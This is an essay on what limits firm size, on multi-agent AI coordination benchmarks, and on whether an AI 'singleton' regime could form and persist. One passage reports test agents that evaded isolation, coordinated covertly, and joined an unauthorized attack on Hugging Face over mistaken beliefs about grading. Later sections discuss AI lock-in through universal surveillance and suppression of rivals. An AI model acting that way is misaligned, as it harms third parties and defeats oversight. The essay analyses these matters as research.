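The cost of transport and communication in the United States has fallen steadily since before the Civil War. *Chandler in a Larger Frame* (Langlois 2003) describes how small separate businesses gave way in the late nineteenth century to large firms that ran many stages of production themselves, and how those firms had lost much ground to networks of specialists by the end of the twentieth century. This history suggests that cheaper communication does not consistently favour either managing or trading.

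Langlois thinks it matters whether a new opportunity requires several stages of production to change together. Ford's moving assembly line needed huge numbers of identical parts, but its suppliers were small general workshops, and one that made radiators might have made mostly tin buckets. Ford made the parts itself because it was still inventing the methods by trial and error and couldn't yet teach them to its suppliers.

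When buyers and sellers share a standard, each stage of production can change on its own. Cheap transport let merchants ship wheat from the Midwest in bulk, mixing grain from many farms, so farmers had less reason to grow good wheat. The Chicago Board of Trade responded by defining grades and hiring inspectors, which let strangers trade wheat they had never seen. The railways and the telegraph also helped cigarette makers and mail-order companies run national businesses from one place. Cheaper transport and communication therefore enlarged some firms and helped others to trade.

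Much later, standards for home loans and personal computers let separate firms divide up work that large firms had done internally. Langlois notes that companies such as Intel and Microsoft are large but do far fewer stages of production themselves than the old industrial giants did. His account rests on selected cases, and he describes this kind of explanation as complex and dependent on historical accident, so it doesn't predict whether a new technology will move work into firms or out of them.

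Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite cases in which computers moved decisions to the center. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. But Walmart's system also gave outside suppliers live sales figures, which made it easier to buy from them without owning them, so it lowered the cost of trading as well as the cost of managing.

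The two histories are easier to reconcile because a firm can grow within one line of business while doing fewer stages of the work. Walmart can run more shops than anyone else and still leave soap-making to other companies. The share of American retail sales that went to the four largest companies rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig read such figures as evidence of centralization. But a rising market share doesn't show that one owner is taking over more kinds of activity. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that firms which invested heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales and not in staff. Those firms could have automated their work, or they could equally have bought more of it from others. Neither trend isolates the effect of computers from other causes, such as the spread of national chains and private-equity buyouts.

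If AI follows the pattern Langlois describes, integrated firms would have the advantage while companies are working out how to organize AI agents, and specialists would gain once common standards settle. AI could shorten the first period, because a firm that has found a good method can copy the agents that use it. It could sell those copies to its suppliers, or use them to open a division that competes with its suppliers.

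## How groups of AI agents have coordinated so far

In the model of Imas and colleagues, a firm of AI workers can grow without limit only if the workers coordinate well enough. Researchers have begun to measure coordination among *agents*, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can use tools such as a web browser. A group usually consists of several copies of one model with different instructions. Results go out of date quickly, so each one applies only to the models named with it.

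Imas and colleagues think that today's AI systems coordinate poorly, citing evidence that groups of agents fail at 41 to 87% of tasks. That range comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,642 records of runs by seven popular systems using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A run failed if it missed the objective of the task. The paper sorts the failures into three groups: bad system design, weak checking of results, and "inter-agent misalignment". The last group mostly covers breakdowns in communication, as when two agents interpret the same task differently, rather than conflicts of goals.

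A single agent might have failed at many of the same tasks, and Cemri and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the limits of the models, so the 41 to 87% failure rates don't show how much coordination hurts performance. Measuring that would require comparing a group with a single agent that has the same resources.

### One agent against several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* with nine models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each arrangement the same tools and prompts and about the same total amount of reasoning. In some groups, the agents never communicated, and a program joined their answers together. In others, the agents debated as equals, and in others they worked under a manager agent that handed out tasks and checked the results.

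The table shows how often each arrangement succeeded on four of the six sets of tasks, and on all six together.

| Tasks | One agent | No contact | Equals | Manager and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |
| All six sets | 47% | 37% | 48% | 46% |

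In the financial tasks, one worker could read the news and regulations while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. The manager then needed only their conclusions. A single agent had to do all of this in sequence and didn't search widely enough.

The crafting tasks don't divide up like this. To make a stone wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the grid and crafted the wall. A managed group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took only a single step, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The group used much of its limited reasoning on messages and had less left for the task. On these tasks, all the groups had success rates 39 to 70% lower than the lone agent's, which is the loss that Imas and colleagues cite.

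Averaged over all the tasks, the groups scored 0.3% below the single agents. Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to stop helping once a lone agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. If that is right, using a group will help less on any given task as models improve. But the pattern rests on only six sets of tasks, and after allowing for that, the researchers consider the statistical term behind it suggestive, not confirmed.

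Imas and colleagues also cite a finding that uncoordinated groups amplify errors up to 17.2 times. Kim and colleagues estimated that figure from the text that agents produced, as a measure of the extra work that failures between agents create. It can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because lone agents already failed 53% of the time. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as one agent. The 17.2 is also hard to interpret because it comes from agents that had no contact with one another, and the measure did not help predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures.

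### Managers and equals

Overall, groups of equals and groups with a manager did about equally well, at 48% and 46%. Managed groups kept better track of information, leaving out something already established in 8% of cases, compared with 16 to 25% for the baseline. Agents that had a manager and could also talk to each other did slightly worse, at 45%, and took 44 turns to finish a task that a lone agent finished in 7. They misread messages, disagreed about who was doing what or lost track of the shared state in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for groups with only a manager.

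Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company on web research tasks. In managed groups, strong workers under a weak manager did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, weak managers with strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for groups made up entirely of the strong model. Across a wider set of mixtures, though, managed groups scored on average 12.6 percentage points below groups that used only the stronger model, while mixed groups of equals scored 2 points above. A head office that uses several models to catch shared mistakes may therefore get worse work, though part of the loss here probably comes from including weaker models.

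Discussion can also destroy the independence that makes a second opinion useful. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities together. In one case, they criticized each other's answers until the group dropped a minority view that was correct. In another, each agent passed its work to the next, and the later ones settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often groups fail in these ways.

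A larger test of an AI manager took place in March 2026, when one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 directed 141 others on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition (*Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, 2026). The agents had to write proofs that a program called Rocq could check. The manager began with four teams working on three problems each, and the group solved four problems in 1.8 hours and seven in 5.2 hours. The manager then added specialists, including 55 to prove intermediate steps and 36 to repair errors.

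The later work went badly. The manager sent more than 80 agents to each of two hard problems, with some working on both, and many of them tried much the same approach to the same difficulty. The agents were all copies of one model, and the strategies suggested to them all came from the manager. A human research director could make the same mistake, but her staff would be more likely to bring ideas of their own. The experiment didn't compare the group with a single agent given the same computing time, so it can't show whether the manager was worth having.

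An ordinary office task may not need a manager. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared one agent working in business software with a pair in which one agent planned and the other carried out the plan. The pair did modestly better when the model was weak, but it always cost more. On one of the software systems, the pair improved on the lone agent in 24 tasks, 13 of them from the hardest category, so a separate planner may be worth having when a job has many linked steps.

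### More agents or more time

Someone with a fixed amount of computing can run more agents or let one agent think for longer. Imas and colleagues report early experiments by Ord (2026) in which a group's output grew as a power of its size, with an exponent between 0.48 and 0.68, well below the threshold of 1 in their model. At those exponents, a hundred agents would produce 9 to 23 times as much as one. Imas and colleagues also report that adding agents yields about half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. They caution that these figures probably understate the value of a group, because a group can finish sooner.

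Other comparisons suggest that whether a group of agents does better than a lone agent depends on how long the lone agent is allowed to think. *PACE* (2026), a review of research on groups of agents, describes an experiment by Tran and Kiela (2026). When each chain of reasoning was limited to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the groups scored about 8 points out of 100 higher. From 500 tokens upward, the lone agent scored 1 to 3.5 points higher. The groups seem to have done better at 100 tokens only because the lone agent had to stop too early.

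A lone agent can also run out of ideas. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), single agents working on a machine-learning problem scored an average of 52.0 after 6 hours and only 52.7 after 12. A team of two that worked for 6 hours, using the same computing time as one agent working for 12, scored 57.4. But the better of two agents that never communicated scored 57.6. The gain came mostly from making a second attempt, and sharing what they learned gave the team no measurable benefit.

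The researchers had only ten team runs, so they could have missed a small benefit from sharing. At 120 hours of computing, the teams appeared to be 4 points ahead of separate agents working for 6 hours each, but they were about 2 points behind in a smoothed version of the same data.

Whether the gain favors larger firms depends on its source. A company that makes two separate attempts and keeps the better one needs hardly any coordination, and two rival companies would also make two attempts between them. Unified control would let the company use the better result everywhere, but a market can do much the same if the winner sells to everyone.

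Groups have a clearer advantage when a task divides into parts that don't affect each other. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents had to plan the movements of robots on two floors of a building, and robots on different floors could never collide. In the team, each agent saw only its own floor. The team met the targets for both floors in 19 of 20 runs, while a lone agent planning both floors did so in 9 of 20. The team was also about ten minutes faster in the typical run. The lone agent had to keep track of both floors, while each agent in the team could safely ignore the other floor.

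### The cost of handing over context

An agent's *context* is everything it has in front of it, including its instructions, what it has read and what it has tried. Liu adds up contextual transaction cost, the cost of making one agent's context usable by another, over every step of a task. The total includes handoffs, lossy summaries, checking, time, tokens, any shift in meaning and controlling what each agent may do. Dividing the work among agents is worthwhile only if the gains from specialization, speed, variety and checking are larger than this cost plus the extra computing and risk.

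Suppose one agent has read a 50,000-word contract and another has to review its conclusions, and reading costs $1 per 1,000 words. Reading the whole contract would cost the reviewer $50. Reading a 500-word summary would cost $0.50, but there is a 10% chance that the summary omits an important clause, and missing that clause costs $300. The summary therefore costs $30.50 on average, so the reviewer should use it. If missing the clause cost $1,000, the summary would cost $100.50 on average, and the reviewer should read the contract. A reviewer isn't worth having if it improves the result by less than the lower of these two costs, even if it is honest, capable and has the same goals as the first agent.

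This explains much of the difference between the financial and crafting tasks. In the financial tasks, each worker could reduce a lot of reading to a few conclusions, and losing the rest did little harm. In the crafting tasks, each step depended on the exact state of the game after the previous one, so each worker needed nearly all the information the others had.

Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a group of ten, compared with 7 for one agent. With their average limit of 4,800 tokens per task, one agent could use about 670 tokens per turn, but a group of ten would have only about 30, barely enough for a sentence. They concluded that groups of more than three or four agents have too few tokens per turn to reason well.

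That limit depends partly on the fixed token allowance. A firm that expected a large group to do better could pay for more tokens if the improvement was worth the price. Kim and colleagues tried groups of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro in a group of equals peaked with fewer. Nine is also far fewer than the thousands of agents a large company would run. The researchers add that agents currently have to write out their reasoning as text, and that models able to share their internal states directly might coordinate with much less overhead.

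Liu explored the idea in a simulation of 8,000 office tasks. Compared with a lone agent, a hierarchy lowered the chance of success by about 12 percentage points and a debating committee lowered it by 24. Agents that all wrote to one shared record of the task raised it by about 20 points. The simulation assumes that handoffs and debate have certain drawbacks, so the results show what follows from Liu's theory but don't test it.

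Liu also ran real models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on tasks such as repairing software and reviewing legal documents. The lone agents succeeded in all 12 of their runs, averaging 92 out of 100 for quality. Agents with a shared record also succeeded every time and scored 94, while a chain of planner, solver, reviewer and editor scored 89 and failed twice. The lone agents did far better on Liu's measure of efficiency, but that measure penalizes contextual transaction cost, so it was bound to favor an agent working alone. With two weaker models, the chain succeeded in five of eight runs and the lone agent in four. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

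### What the agents were trying to do

None of these experiments checked whether the agents shared a goal. Copies of one model can have different goals if each has its own part of the task. When a group fails, its members may have misunderstood each other, lacked the ability, or been trying to do different things. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that fail because they are unreliable from agents that fail "competently", by pursuing individual goals well. Most of the failures it describes come from unreliability, but both kinds look the same in a benchmark score.

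Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that agents trained in groups easily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the work, Imas and colleagues report. He credits coordination between agents with less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs. The agents may find it hard to learn how to divide work, or their training may reward each agent in a way that gives it no reason to help the others. Better communication would not solve the second problem.

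Liu's theory attributes the behavior of agent groups to their prompts, memory, tools and permissions, and does not account for agents having different aims. Liu wrote on July 1, 2026 that agents do not "form informal coalitions". That month, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Imas and colleagues, the agents had come to share false beliefs about how the test would grade them.

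Nobody gave the agents that aim, so the incident shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate on an aim of their own. Poor benchmark results therefore don't prove that agents can't work together. But the agents may not have been goal-aligned. Each may have wanted a good grade for itself and joined because the attack seemed to help, much as rival companies might lobby together against a tax.

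Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time. If a group succeeds once every agent can see everything the others have seen, the problem was communication. If an agent fails at its part even with all the information it needs, the problem was ability. To test for differing aims, researchers could give two agents a choice like the one between the battery and paint projects, where one agent must let its own project fail for the group to gain more. Both agents would need to know what each project was worth, since otherwise distrust alone could explain a refusal. They would also need to be unaware of the test, because an agent that cared only about its own project might still give up the block if it expected a grader to reward cooperation.

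## From the limits of firms to a single AI regime

AI agents that shared a goal and coordinated well could staff a very large firm or a government. Some writers think that one AI system, or one group of people with loyal AI systems, might end up with authority over everyone.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls such an authority a *singleton*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice because it enforces only a few background rules. The agency need not run everything itself, so people living under it might still own businesses and trade.

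The history of firms seems to offer some reassurance to anyone who fears a single AI regime. The argument is that firms stop growing because unified control costs more as it covers more, and that whatever raises this cost would affect any unified controller, including an AI regime. A regime that tried to control everything would therefore weaken or break up.

Bostrom accepts part of this. He writes that some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy, and that the resulting waste might or might not exceed the gains from preventing arms races and other coordination failures. He still thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually.

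### What the size of firms can show

Suppose a giant firm spends 103 to make what smaller firms make for 100. It would lose customers and shrink. The same would happen if it spent 150, so the absence of giant firms shows that their costs are higher than those of smaller firms, but not how much higher. A sole controller with the same 3% disadvantage would get about 3% less from its resources, and it would have no competitor to undersell it. In the data Canbäck reviewed, costs stay level over a wide range of output, which suggests that the disadvantage of size is often small.

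Laws also limit firms. Antitrust rules block some mergers, and other rules may make large firms less effective. Klein (1996), in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization*, describes Mark Roe's argument that American law weakened shareholders by stopping banks from owning industrial companies and by hindering takeovers. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises went further and blamed corporate bureaucracy on governments, whose taxes, hiring rules and threats of prosecution made it harder to judge managers by profit. Regulation can't be the whole explanation, since the broken promises Williamson describes can happen without it. But a sole controller would write its own rules, so it could avoid whatever part of the problem comes from the law.

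Courts, however, give firms an advantage that a sole controller lacks. A firm relies on a state to punish theft and enforce contracts, while a sole controller has to do this itself and can't offer anyone an independent judge. If it promises to leave a private business alone and later seizes it, the owner has nobody to appeal to, whereas the seller in Williamson's commitment problem could at least try an outside court. Private owners under such a regime might therefore invest less than they do now.

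### Planning without outside prices

The objection that applies most directly to a controller of everything comes from a debate about socialism. In 1920 Mises argued that a planner who owned all the factories and materials could not work out the cheapest way to make something.

Suppose a planner can build a power line with 100 tonnes of copper and 50 years of labor, or with 200 tonnes of aluminum and 40 years of labor. If copper costs 10 a tonne, aluminum 3 and a year of labor 20, the copper line costs 2,000 and the aluminum line 1,400. If copper costs 5 and aluminum 6, the copper line costs 1,500 and the aluminum line 2,000. The planner can know every engineering fact about both lines and still not know which wastes more, because that depends on what else people could do with the metal. When separate owners bid for copper, their bids show how much it is worth in other uses, but a single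 owner of all the copper has no such bids to use.

Klein emphasizes that this is not a problem of motivation. Even if everyone worked as hard for the planner as for themselves, the planner would still have to decide what to tell them to do, and if the plan were wrong, workers who shared the planner's goals would still carry it out.

Hayek's 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, adds the problem of local knowledge. One person knows that a truck is about to drive home half empty, and another knows where to find spare stock if deliveries stop. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote his conclusion that the data for a whole society are never "given" to a single mind. Hayek thought that prices let people use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. When copper becomes more expensive, its users use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has flooded or someone has found a new use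 for it.

Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, applied the argument to the transfer prices that firms use to judge their divisions. If other manufacturers sell the same chip, the company can use their price, and Rothbard thought even one other producer was enough. If the company is the only maker and the only user of a chip, he called any price it invents "only an arbitrary symbol". He concluded that no firm could grow to absorb the whole market for a capital good, let alone become what he called One Big Firm. Klein sees this as the upper limit that other theories of the firm lack, and in his post about Google's autonomous units he still preferred Mises's explanation to Williamson's.

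Rothbard's conclusion seems too strong for firms. A car maker doesn't go bankrupt just because it designs an engine block that nobody else makes or uses. It can add up the market prices of the iron, labor and machine time in each block and compare the price of the finished car with what rivals charge. It may still misjudge how much the block is worth, but the error is limited because the inputs and the finished car have market prices. Klein himself notes that large firms typically arise where outside markets are poorly developed, and that there was little empirical work on the prices firms use internally.

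A sole controller that owned everything would have no outside prices. The Soviet Union did have them, because it existed alongside market economies, and Mises argued that its planners could keep accounts only because they could look up prices abroad. No industrial economy has ever run without outside prices, so nobody knows how badly one would do.

This objection applies only to a regime that does all the planning. If a sole controller lets separate owners trade, it can use their prices, as a firm does. It then needs those owners to believe it will leave their property alone.

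### Could a computer work out the prices?

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist on the other side of the debate, proposed that planners find prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply. In 1965 he wrote that computers had made trial and error unnecessary because they could solve all the equations in less than a second. Klein replies that Lange obviously hadn't used a computer much. But computers have improved a great deal since either of them wrote, and the writer Gwern Branwen points out in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables.

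A computer can even calculate prices without a market. Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of steel and 80 workers. A plow takes 2 tonnes and one worker and is worth 30, while a bicycle takes 1 tonne and one worker and is worth 20. If *a* is the number of plows and *b* the number of bicycles, the planner wants the largest possible value of

30*a* + 20*b*, where 2*a* + *b* ≤ 100 and *a* + *b* ≤ 80.

The best plan is 20 plows and 60 bicycles, worth 1,800. With one more tonne of steel, the planner could make 21 plows and 59 bicycles, worth 1,810, so an extra tonne of steel is worth 10. One more worker is also worth 10. Economists call these values *shadow prices*. The planner could use them to choose between two power lines, just as a firm uses market prices.

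But someone has to tell the computer that a bicycle is worth 20. Suppose people would give up only 14 for one. The best plan is then 50 plows and no bicycles, worth 1,500, while the plan the computer chose is worth only 1,440. Steel is actually worth 15 a tonne, and 30 of the workers would be better employed elsewhere. A faster computer would make the same mistake, because the error is in the value it was given.

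In a market, the planner's mistake would show up when people refused to pay 20. A mistake about production methods might show up too, because someone who found a way to make a plow with 1.5 tonnes of steel could undersell everyone who used 2. Klein, following Mises, argues that this kind of testing is the main thing planners lose. Entrepreneurs bet their own money on products and methods that may not work, and the prices of machines and materials result from those bets. Mises thought that planners could not reproduce this by asking officials to act like investors, because the officials wouldn't be risking anything of their own.

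A sole controller could recover much of this information. Lange's scheme let people spend money on consumer goods, so its planners would have learned that bicycles were worth only 14. The controller could also test different ways of making plows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that Walmart's analysis of its sales data can now beat a shopkeeper's knowledge of which customers like peppermint ice cream. But Walmart learns from customers who can shop elsewhere and from suppliers who can refuse its terms.

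*Economic Calculation and the Organization of Markets* connects the calculation problem to Coase, arguing that the problem would not exist in a world without transaction costs. AI should therefore shrink the problem as it makes information cheaper to gather and check. A person with a different opinion and enough money to act on it without permission may be hardest to replace. A regime could give some of its AI agents budgets and tell them to bet against the plan, but if they were copies of the planner, they would tend to share its mistakes.

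### Errors that nobody corrects

Branwen is concerned with what happens when planners are wrong, more than with whether they can calculate. He imagines running a business in which the only feedback is whether it eventually goes bankrupt. Learning this way is very slow, because bankruptcy provides one piece of information about billions of decisions. A firm's internal plans improve much faster because managers can measure something every day, but it may be the wrong thing. Bankruptcy is useful because it doesn't depend on the managers' measurements.

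Suppose 20 companies deliver parcels, and five wrongly believe that customers care more about speed than about breakages. Those five lose business to the rest. If one controller ran every delivery and made the same mistake, all the parcels would arrive quickly, many would be broken, and the controller would record a success.

Branwen also gives a reason not to expect too much from competition. Natural selection needs variation, selection and replication, and companies have only the first two. A successful company can't copy itself, and its spin-offs may lack whatever made it good, so large differences in efficiency between companies persist. If Branwen is right, a sole controller that abolished competition between human firms would lose less than economists sometimes suppose. But software can be copied exactly, so competition between AI firms might spread good methods much faster, in which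 case a regime that prevented it would lose more.

Investors correct some errors before a company goes bankrupt. Klein describes Henry Manne's 1965 argument that when managers waste money, the share price falls, and an outsider can profit by buying the company and replacing them. A contributor to the online forum Liberty Matters (2022) thinks Mises put too much emphasis on prices and too little on the fact that firms, unlike the state, can be replaced by others. On that view, it would not be enough for a sole controller to let people trade, because traders could correct its estimate of what copper is worth but couldn't replace the controller.

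Bostrom sees the same danger. When a state adopts a ruinous policy, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its citizens an example to follow. None of this could happen to a bad singleton. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself.

Such variety would help correct mistakes about methods. If one region grew more food with a different kind of irrigation, the center could use that method elsewhere. Variety would do little to correct a mistaken goal, because the center would judge every region by that goal. A controller that valued steel for its own sake would copy whichever region made the most steel.

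### Waste without breakup

A wasteful firm shrinks because its customers buy from someone else, its owners sell parts of it, or its staff leave, as Houston Oil's explorers did. Each of these requires alternatives outside the firm.

Suppose a sole controller could produce 1,000 a year, but its planning mistakes reduce this to 700, and it needs to spend 50 to stay in power. It could lose 300 every year without coming any closer to collapse. A rival would change this. If the controller's economy grew by 2% a year and an equally large rival's grew by 3%, the rival's economy would be more than two and a half times the size of the controller's after a century.

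Delay need not split a regime either. In Van Zandt's model, a large organization leaves most decisions to its parts because the center's information is old. Delegating this much can be dangerous for an empire run by people, since a governor with an army may stop taking orders. AI governors that shared the center's goal would not want to rule separately. They might still disagree about the facts, and a serious enough disagreement could divide them, but each would have reason to look for the error before breaking away.

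Waste could still bring a regime down if it affected the regime's own defenses. A controller would survive misjudging how many bicycles people wanted, but might not survive misjudging the loyalty of its security forces. Human regimes make such mistakes more likely by punishing people who report bad news. A regime served by AI systems aligned with its goals should get more accurate information.

### The case for lasting AI institutions

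Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that an institution run by AI systems could pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They do not claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

Their argument begins with storage. Writing preserves only part of what the writer thought, but an institution could store whole AI minds that understood its goals and ask them about cases the founders never imagined. It could protect those minds from damage by keeping copies in many places and comparing them. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point in the data, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001% of the time.

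The institution would also need its AI systems to stay loyal. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system the goals its designers intend. But they think the problem would be easier for a dominant institution than it is for today's companies. The institution could use slow, expensive methods because no competitor would be using cheaper ones. It could often reset its systems to a well-tested state, much as Shulman had proposed for emulations, and have fresh copies supervise experienced ones. It could also refuse to consider any argument that seemed to change its systems' values. In the extreme, it could stop philosophical and technological progress altogether.

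Finnveden and colleagues accept that such a regime would be very wasteful. They are especially confident that it could last for millions of years on Earth because a completely stagnant society could do so. The costs that limit firms are therefore not an objection to their argument, as long as the regime has no rivals.

The institution would finally have to defend itself. One method they consider is having a loyal AI system watch each person constantly. They estimate that, at 2022 prices, computing power equal to roughly one human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world produced. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, which they think could happen, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year. They also think much less surveillance might be enough if the institution could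 stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space.

No government has come close to lasting a million years, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the usual causes of collapse would be absent under a single AI regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Coups need soldiers or police who are willing to join or stand aside. They also cite Bryan Caplan's claim that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. If Caplan is right, waste helped bring down the Soviet system because party members could compare it with other societies, which nobody could do under a sole controller.

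### Where the case is weakest

Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues supply much of the detail he left out, but some serious doubts remain.

Neither majority votes nor supervisors can be relied on to catch a flaw that training has given to every copy. Finnveden and colleagues suggest examining the systems' internal computations to find such flaws, but they admit they have no argument that rules out every way an AI system's values might change as it learns.

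Nobody could confirm in advance that a regime was stable enough. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, it would need an average annual chance of failure below about 1 in 1.4 million. A century without a failure would be almost no evidence that the risk was that low. Finnveden and colleagues reply in part that a regime could start with enough stability for a few decades and improve over time. That makes the first steps easier, but it also requires the regime to keep learning, and they fear that learning might change its values.

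A regime that avoided this by ceasing to learn could face a problem it no longer knew how to solve. They think an AI civilization could survive most natural disasters, for example by storing enough energy to last years without sunlight. They are less sure about computer security, since a single attack might do worldwide damage if one institution ran everything. A world with many separate systems might lose only some of them.

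All of this also assumes the regime is already dominant. Before then it has rivals, and waste matters as much to it as to any firm. It might get past this stage through a sudden technological lead, which Bostrom thinks plausible. Or most of the world's powers might agree to form the regime, perhaps by jointly building AI systems to enforce their compromise.

The size of the coalition's initial lead would then matter a lot. Suppose it starts with 90% of the world economy and, because of waste, grows by 2% a year while the outsiders grow by 3%. The outsiders would need about 225 years to catch up, which would give the coalition plenty of time to absorb or suppress them. If it started with 30%, the same waste would leave it further behind every year.
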